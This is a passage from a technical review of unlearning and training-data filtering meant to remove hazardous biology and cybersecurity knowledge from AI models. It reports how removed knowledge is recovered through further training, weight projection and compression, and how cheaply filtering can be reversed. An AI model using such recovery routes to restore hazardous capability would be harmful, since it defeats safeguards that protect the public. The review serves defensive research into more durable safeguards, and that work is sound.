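| Trained further on hazardous biology text | 59.0% | 33.6% | 57.5% |
| Trained further on hazardous computer security text | 58.1% | 42.3% | 58.2% |
| Average shift removed | 62.8% | 41.2% | 57.4% |
| Selected weights set to zero | 57.2% | 38.7% | 56.5% |

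New learning can't explain most of these recoveries. Training on text about computer security raised biology accuracy from 26.8% to 58.1%, even though that text doesn't contain the answers to biology questions. Setting weights to zero also recovered knowledge, and it can't add new facts to a model.

The researchers recovered the most knowledge by editing the weights directly. They measured the average shift that unlearning had caused in the model's representations, then removed that direction using the projection method described at the start of this report. An average shift contains far too little information to answer more than a thousand questions, so the answers must still have been in the weights.

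Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the removed knowledge. Only hazardous or closely related text restored it, probably because only such text triggers the shift that unlearning had added, and training can then undo it. This may not hold for other methods. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for harmless, unrelated tasks reversed unlearning.

A failed relearning test is weak evidence that knowledge is gone. Dang and colleagues also used a vector associated with truthful answers in place of the random one. When they trained this model further on the biology text, its biology accuracy fell from 29.7% to 25.3%. Its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 54.9% to 47.4%, so the training had damaged the model. The relearning test alone would have made the removal look permanent, but removing the average shift restored biology accuracy to 62.8%.

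### The same test across many methods

Ataee and Triantafillou gave 11 of their 12 methods the same relearning test, briefly training each unlearned model on a small part of the hazardous text. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training. General accuracy is accuracy on the MMLU subjects that are not close to the hazardous topics.

| Method | Biology | Computer security | General |
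|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% → 69.7% | 27.3% → 42.5% | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 39.3% → 45.3% | 64.1% → 65.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

The original model scored 69.8% in biology, 44.2% in computer security and 65.7% on general subjects. Excluding collapsed models, further training raised accuracy on the two hazardous topics most for models treated with adaptive RMU and RMU, the methods that had looked best beforehand. The average increase was 30.2 points for adaptive RMU and 27.4 for RMU, compared with 5.9 for DPO. These two methods also showed the largest increases on Llama 3.2 3B, and RMU showed the largest on Zephyr.

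The first five models all ended within about a point of the original in biology, so none of them retained a substantial part of the apparent removal. This result matters more than the ranking, because a model that had lost more could also regain more.

This test has no comparison model that never learned the material, so the models might have learned the answers from the training text. Results from models that unlearning had barely changed make this unlikely. One of them, treated with a method called ATU, still got about 30% of the biology questions wrong, and the same training raised its accuracy only from 69.8% to 70.5%. If the text could teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, it should have helped this model more, although the questions it still got wrong may have been the hardest.

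Gradient ascent made the model collapse to the point where it could no longer answer general questions either, so its seemingly perfect resistance to relearning is misleading. The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, rose about a thousandfold on ordinary text and by a factor of about $10^{72}$ on the hazardous text.

On Zephyr, gradient ascent gave a different result. The model had again fallen to guessing on every subject, but further training raised its average accuracy on the hazardous topics by 16.5 points, more than half of what it had lost. Some knowledge of these topics had probably survived, because the ability to answer questions would not by itself lift the score this far above guessing. The training may still have worked by repairing general damage rather than by specifically reversing the removal of hazardous knowledge. Another method, gradient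 difference, had damaged the same model just as badly, but further training then raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Interpreting the score on hazardous questions therefore requires scores on unrelated subjects, both before and after further training.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Ataee and Triantafillou's main proposal, TRIAGE, looks inside the model for signs of such damage. For each weight $\theta_i$, it measures how sensitive the loss on a set of texts $C$ is to that weight:

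$$F_i=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2 .$$

It then calculates how much the whole list of sensitivities changed during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed the list by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for harmless text from the same field and 0.2% for general text. Gradient ascent changed it by 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3% respectively, with the largest change for general text, where an unlearning method should have the least effect.

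Among the models that had not collapsed, larger changes on hazardous text were associated with larger recoveries. TRIAGE can help distinguish resistance from collapse, but the researchers stress that a change in sensitivity does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because the weights may only express it differently.

The small change that RMU makes on general text also hides a loss of accuracy in neighbouring fields. On MMLU's 100-question computer security exam, the model treated with ATU answered 82 questions correctly, compared with 58 for RMU and 32 for adaptive RMU. Accuracy over all of MMLU fell much less, from 66.3% to 64.3% with RMU and to 60.4% with adaptive RMU. After further training, accuracy on neighbouring subjects also returned to about its original level.

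### Training on some facts and testing on others

A relearning test is easier to interpret if the training text cannot contain the answers. Xiao and colleagues use a design from 2024 work by Deeb and Roger, which divides the facts into two sets that reveal as little as possible about each other:

1. Unlearn both sets.
2. Train the model further on the first set, which contains 80% of the facts.
3. Test it on the remaining 20%.

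One test of unlearning asks a model for the years of twentieth-century events. The unlearning method RMU reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on held-out questions from 68.4% to 33.0%. Further training on the other events raised it to 64.3%. Learning when one event happened generally doesn't tell a model when an unrelated event happened, so the model had kept nearly all the dates it seemed to have lost.

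Some of the increase could still come from general practice with the questions, and facts are harder to separate in biology, where one mechanism may explain several answers. The result also depends on the training text. In a test from *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with sentence structures like those of the removed material restored almost all the forgotten information, much more than text that resembled the test questions.

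*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents its method, JensUn, as almost irreversible. Its main tests assume the attacker lacks the removed material, so they retrain the model on unrelated facts or on material it was meant to keep. A stronger test also includes part of the removed material. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed by a later version, JensUn++, did not return after further training on the retained material. Resistance to this kind of training helps against accidental recovery, but it is weaker evidence of protection against a deliberate attacker, since Dang and colleagues' model also resisted training on Wikipedia text but recovered almost fully after training on hazardous text.

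### Why the knowledge returns, and a more resistant method

Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason in the principal components of the model's representations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation in representations of the text to be removed. Gradient ascent and the other unlearning methods they examined mostly changed these components. Further training reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, while changes in minor components were more likely to last.

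Their theory explains both observations by the size of the training updates. A direction in which representations vary more also receives larger updates, whether training is removing knowledge or restoring it. If component $k$ has variance $\sigma_k^2$, the share of its change that $T$ steps of further training reverse is approximately

$$1-e^{-a\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. If a dominant component has recovered by 95%, a component with a hundredth of its variance will have recovered by only 3%. The derivation assumes that the model responds linearly to small changes in its weights, which is only roughly true.

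Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore tries to make its changes where they are harder to reverse. Before computing the unlearning loss, it removes the average direction and the largest components from each representation $h$:

$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k .$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average representation, and the other $v_k$ are the largest principal components. INLP also uses a projection, but to delete the directions it finds. MCU uses it to keep these directions out of the loss, so that training concentrates on the rest.

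The team added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that trains parts of each layer to produce outputs unlike the original ones. They also combined MCU with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant components from the training updates. The table gives MLP Breaking's accuracy on held-out questions before and after further training on material for the other questions. The last column in each half, calculated from the team's scores, gives the share of the lost accuracy that further training restored. The questions are a filtered subset of WMDP, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

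| Method | Computer security | Share regained | Biology | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 94% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 85% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 82% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 82% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 45% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 18% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 18% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 9% |

The original model scored 57.6% in computer security and 64.0% in biology. MCU alone made only a small difference. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU then reduced what remained. The combination barely reduced general ability, with MMLU accuracy falling from 65.1% to 64.7% and 64.5% in the two tests.

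The shares slightly overstate MCU's advantage over CIR. CIR had pushed computer security accuracy below chance, to 20.2%, so about 5 of the 17 points the model regained only brought it back to chance. Accuracy after further training is a fairer comparison, and it was still lower with MCU (31.6%) than with CIR (37.2%).

The combination worked less well with RMU. Further training raised computer security accuracy from 31.7% to 43.3%, which still recovered 45% of the loss. Biology accuracy rose from 32.2% to 39.5%.

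When the team removed the same number of random directions from the loss instead of the largest components, accuracy in computer security after further training was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. This supports the explanation that the benefit came from avoiding the dominant directions. In biology, two variants of MCU did worse than CIR alone. Leaving out the average direction raised accuracy after further training to 35.4%, and using only two directions in total raised it to 36.7%.

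MCU also improved on the combination of MLP Breaking and CIR in two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. It is less clear how long the resistance would last, because according to the formula, enough further training would recover even minor components. Xiao and colleagues argue that the updates along these components cancel out across examples, so an attacker could not reliably restore them even with unlimited training. This argument relies on the same simplified theory. They left to future work the effects of prompts designed to extract knowledge and of the precision lost when users compress a model. Ataee and Triantafillou cite a 2025 study in which such compression alone brought back supposedly unlearned knowledge.

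### Comparing with a model that never knew

The most direct way to distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning is to give the same further training to a comparison model that never had the knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model and a comparison model both score 27% on a set of questions. After the same short training, the unlearned model scores 58% and the comparison model 31%. New learning from the training text can account for about 4 points of the unlearned model's 31-point gain. The other 27 points are evidence that knowledge had remained in the model.

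If both models reached 31%, the test would show no sign of remaining knowledge. If the unlearned model learned more slowly than the comparison model, unlearning might have made the topic unusually hard to learn, or it might have damaged the model's general ability to learn. The two models should therefore be equally capable in other subjects, and a second test on unrelated new material could show whether the unlearned model still learns normally.

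*UNO* (2025) made this comparison with image generators. It trained unlearned generators on a few images of the kind they were supposed to have forgotten, did the same with a generator trained from the start without such images, and counted how often each produced them afterwards. Every unlearned generator produced fewer of these images than the comparison model when they were handwritten digits, but more when they were celebrity faces from CelebA. The test therefore found no remaining knowledge in the unlearned digit generators and clear traces in the unlearned face generators.

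Researchers can make such a comparison in language models most easily with invented facts. The TOFU benchmark contains questions about 200 fictional authors, and a developer can train one model on all the questions and another on only those it should keep. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses this benchmark to test a method that makes the model uncertain about each token of the unwanted text, but stops once the model is uncertain enough. Between these steps, the method repairs damage to the knowledge the model should keep.

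Their main score combines general usefulness with how improbable the correct answers have become and how little the model's answers overlap with them. When the task was to remove 1% of the authors, BLADE scored at least 0.80, while the comparison model, which had nothing to forget, scored 0.655. The comparison model's answers still shared many words with the correct ones, as plausible guesses about an author often will. A score that rewards less overlap than a model that never learned the facts would produce can favour suppressing them over forgetting them. It also measures only the model's answers, not how quickly the model would relearn the facts.

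Dangerous knowledge is a harder case because models learn it from many documents during their original training. Developers must therefore train the comparison model from scratch without the hazardous material, as they do when they filter the data before training.

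## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can avoid the difficulties of unlearning by removing unwanted text from the data before training, which is called data filtering. But they must decide in advance what to leave out, and if they change their minds, they have to train a new model.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in training data, then trained new models on the remaining text (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering reduced the models' advantage over guessing by about a third, and the models kept their useful abilities.

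### The filter in "Deep Ignorance"

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a more aggressive filter and then tried hard to undo its effect. They used the biology part of the WMDP benchmark as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model lists the key terms in the 24,453 documents of WMDP's biology forget set. A simple program then searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 91% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks.
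2. A small classifier, which the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest. The filter drops a document if the classifier's score exceeds a threshold.

Because the first stage is only a word search, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens came from a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8.4% in the main phase and 9.4% in the final one. The "weak filter" model differed only in the final phase, where the team used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents and removed 5.0%. For both filtered models, the team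 repeated a little of the remaining text so that all three models trained on the same number of tokens.

### Testing for the missing knowledge

A program that always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a model can score well above 25% without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter tests. One removes the questions that three other language models all guessed correctly from the answer options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the options together. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

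On the second test, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the baseline but still somewhat better than guessing.

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training. Circuit breaking changes the model so that its internal representations of hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones, while those of harmless text stay the same. It hid slightly more dangerous knowledge than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly less on the other test. Asking the models questions would therefore have shown little difference between the two methods.

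Neither filter noticeably harmed general ability. The filtered models matched the baseline on MMLU without its biology subjects, and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. But these benchmarks are broad and shallow, and the strong filter removed about one document in twelve. O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing this data could affect the model in ways that standard tests miss.

### Training the filtered models further

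The difference between the methods appeared when the team changed the weights by training each model on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added afterwards. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

A second experiment trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text instead of hazardous biology. This quickly undid the circuit breaking, and the model could again answer hazardous questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since both kinds of model were trained on the same text, that text can't have supplied the answers, which shows that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights. Most relearning tests lack this comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

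Filtering does not, however, stop a model from learning the subject later. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker could undo the effect of the filtering in "Deep Ignorance" for less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 training steps is not very much. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce. This would not stop an attacker who already has such text.

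The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology text to the final training phase. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text taught the models to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

### Answers supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the prompt provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did badly even with it.

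Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it harder to extract answers by supplying passages, giving worked examples in the prompt, or disturbing the model's internal representations. But no combination withstood an attacker who first trained the model further and then supplied passages.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. Someone who can find the right abstract can also read it, so a model that repeats its contents helps little. A model that combines many documents into a plan would help more, but the test did not measure this. If the model stays on a company's servers, the weakness could be useful, because the company could connect the model to a restricted library only for trusted users.

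### Filtering words instead of documents

Dangerous details may take up only a few sentences of an otherwise useful document. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) therefore filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

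Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term. The team then tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still receives the tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Filtering tokens reduced the model's medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to its ability in biology.

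Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest model, an ordinary one would need about 30 times less after document filtering and more than 7,000 times less after token removal. The computation for an efficiently trained model grows roughly with the square of its size. By that rule, after document filtering the largest model would predict medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters, and after token removal about as well as one with 20 million.

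Both factors grew with model size. Medical knowledge still increased with size in filtered models, but more slowly than in unfiltered ones. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of dangerous ability needs to know the filtered model's absolute ability as well as its gap from an unfiltered model.

Filtering also made the ability harder to restore, and how much harder depended on the method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much training text to regain its medical ability as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. Document filtering had a much larger advantage in "Deep Ignorance". The two studies differed in their subjects, measures and rival safeguards, but the size of the advantage probably also depends on how thoroughly a filter removes its subject.

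A model trained on data with a subject filtered out can still learn to refuse questions about that subject, but how well it learns seems to depend on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

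### When the filter makes mistakes

Every filter misses some hazardous text and removes some that is harmless. When Rathi and Radford deliberately gave some tokens the wrong label, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but this also made the models worse at other subjects.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the classifier in "Deep Ignorance" catches 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of 44%. More than half of the documents it flags are therefore harmless. Their alternative, selective gradient masking, trains on everything but confines the chosen subject to a small part of the network, which the developer later deletes. The procedure depends on how the text is labelled:

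| Text | Parts of the network in use | Parts that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the chosen subject | All | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Not labelled | All | All |

The method can tolerate missing labels because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved part has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates the same part. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the remaining network was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary network would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to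 64 million parameters.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology. At the same level of general knowledge, their model contained less knowledge of biology than models trained without the biology articles, and less than models trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well. Reaching the same general ability took about 5% more computation.

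Further training restored biology performance to the ordinary model's level after 350 steps, compared with 325 for the narrower filter, 350 for the broader one and 50 for RMU. Confinement was therefore about as durable as filtering. Its small lead over the narrower filter may be partly due to the confined model's slightly weaker general ability, because the lead disappeared late in training when the researchers compared that model with a filtered one of equal general ability.

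### Removable modules for several subjects

A developer may want to give virologists one version of a model and the public another. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train a single network with small extra modules, one for each restricted subject. At each layer, the output is

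$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main part, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch that is either 1 or 0. The main part is always on. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the main part only some of the time. Switching the module off after training removes most of what the network learned about virology.

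Roland and colleagues tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 means nothing is missing, and lower scores mean better removal. With complete labels, the modules came close to separate filtered models at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The one exception was an unusually high score at the largest size for virology, the subject they were meant to keep. The team attributes it to how the method's settings interact with model size.

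With half the labels missing, the average score for restricted subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering did worse because it treated all the unlabelled text as harmless. The score with modules is still far from zero, but even a perfect filter would not reach zero, because some ability to predict virology papers comes from general English and general science.

The modules can also be combined. Four switches give 16 versions of the model from one training run, and no module worked worse when all of them were switched on. Training small add-ons after the main network worked as well as the modules when only one was in use, but worse when several were.

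The evidence that confined knowledge stays removed is more limited than the evidence for filtering. Roland and colleagues trained their models further on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. If a restricted subject overlaps heavily with a permitted one, no arrangement of modules can separate them cleanly.

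### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues examined how well filtering works in models that learn from biological sequences. A protein language model treats a protein as a text written in amino acids and learns to predict the ones hidden during training. Such models help researchers design medicines, but they could also help someone modify a virus.

In this October 2026 study, the team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with a design called ESM-2. The narrowest data filter left out the proteins of viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the training data. The broadest left out all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, about 4.8%.

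Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and the rankings were compared with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect. Filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, with no significant drop in smaller models. In another test, the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch each other. Precision for viral proteins fell by 1.7 percentage points at 650 million parameters and by 2.8 at 3 billion.

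Most of the average decline in performance came from one virus family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. It was the only family for which the team could be confident that the largest model had become worse at ranking mutations. Filtering can only prevent a model from gaining abilities it would otherwise have learned, so it can have little effect where the unfiltered model already performs poorly.

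Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time. It slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, but much less than it improved predictions for viral ones.

Recovery took more computation in larger models, which Maiwald and colleagues think could be an obstacle for much larger ones. The largest model needed three to six times as much computation as the one with 650 million parameters. But it uses about four times as much computation per token, so this increase does not show that it needed more data. The team also trained only one model for each size and filter, which makes the trend less certain.

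The main difference from "Deep Ignorance" is how easily someone can get the filtered data. Both filters take little computing time to reverse, but most viral protein sequences are already in public databases in the form the model needs. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering out some virus families had little effect on the model's performance on the others, which suggests that the model learns about each family mostly from that family's own data. They see this as encouraging for controlling access to data.

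### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include all animals and plants, out of the training data. According to ScienceBlog, they found that the model performed poorly on these genomes, and no better than chance on some tasks.

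Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained it on genomes excluded from its original training data, and some of its weak abilities improved. Nobody can say how much of the ability lost to filtering this restored, because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of such models but does not block it, because the missing data is public.

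Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also tested Evo 2 without training it further. They trained linear probes on its internal representations, as face recognition researchers do with face templates. The probes could partly predict some properties of the excluded viruses that were hardly detectable in the model's ordinary output. In one test, the probes did about as well as an ESM-2 model trained on viral proteins.

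That comparison may make the filter look weaker than it is. The probes were trained on labelled measurements, while the ESM-2 predictions used none, and Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 is relatively poor at viral proteins. Llama 3.1, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences, was a better control. The same kind of probe did clearly worse on its representations, so Evo 2 had learned something from other genomes that also applies to viruses. The Evo 2 probes' predictions were still only modestly accurate, and Wei and colleagues say that they do not show a real-world threat.

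### How far the comparison with faces holds

Face recognition networks learn to represent sex even though nobody labels it for them. The photographs still show each person's sex, and features related to sex help the network tell people apart. The equivalent for a language model would be to delete the headings of virology papers but keep the text. The face networks are therefore not evidence that a model would still learn dangerous material if developers left the material itself out of the training data.

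A photograph contains evidence of the person's sex, which the network only has to preserve in the template. But an exam question usually doesn't contain its answer, so the model must either have already learned the answer or work it out.

Rathi and Radford's filtered models illustrate both cases. A linear probe could tell medical from non-medical words in their representations almost as well as in those of an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models got larger. Yet the filtered models scored near chance on medical exams. They were also worse than the unfiltered model at separating two branches of medicine, which suggests the probe was mostly detecting unfamiliar words.

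The comparison with faces fits Evo 2 better, because a virus's genome contains evidence about the virus, just as a photograph contains evidence about a person. A model that has learned how genomes generally work can represent some of that evidence even if it has never seen a similar virus. The protein models did this too. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, a model trained without viral proteins still got better at ranking viral mutations, by about a third as much as an unfiltered one. Training it further on measurements from non-viral proteins alone also helped, though it remained behind an unfiltered model given the same further training.

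Behaviours may be more like face attributes than facts are. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity can come from many kinds of text. An experiment in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* is consistent with this. Removing the 10% of fine-tuning documents that seemed to have the most influence on a behaviour usually reduced it no more than removing random documents did.

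It is uncertain how well filtering works for dangerous knowledge that falls between isolated facts and properties visible in the input. A model can't deduce the date of an unrelated event, but one that knows enough chemistry and biology might reconstruct part of a missing method from general principles. Tests of recall and exam questions are poor measures of this ability. Rathi and Radford warn that the effect of filtering could shrink again in very capable models, which might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses or from a handful in the prompt. Roland and colleagues saw no such reversal in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but those are far too small to show whether it would happen in the most capable models.
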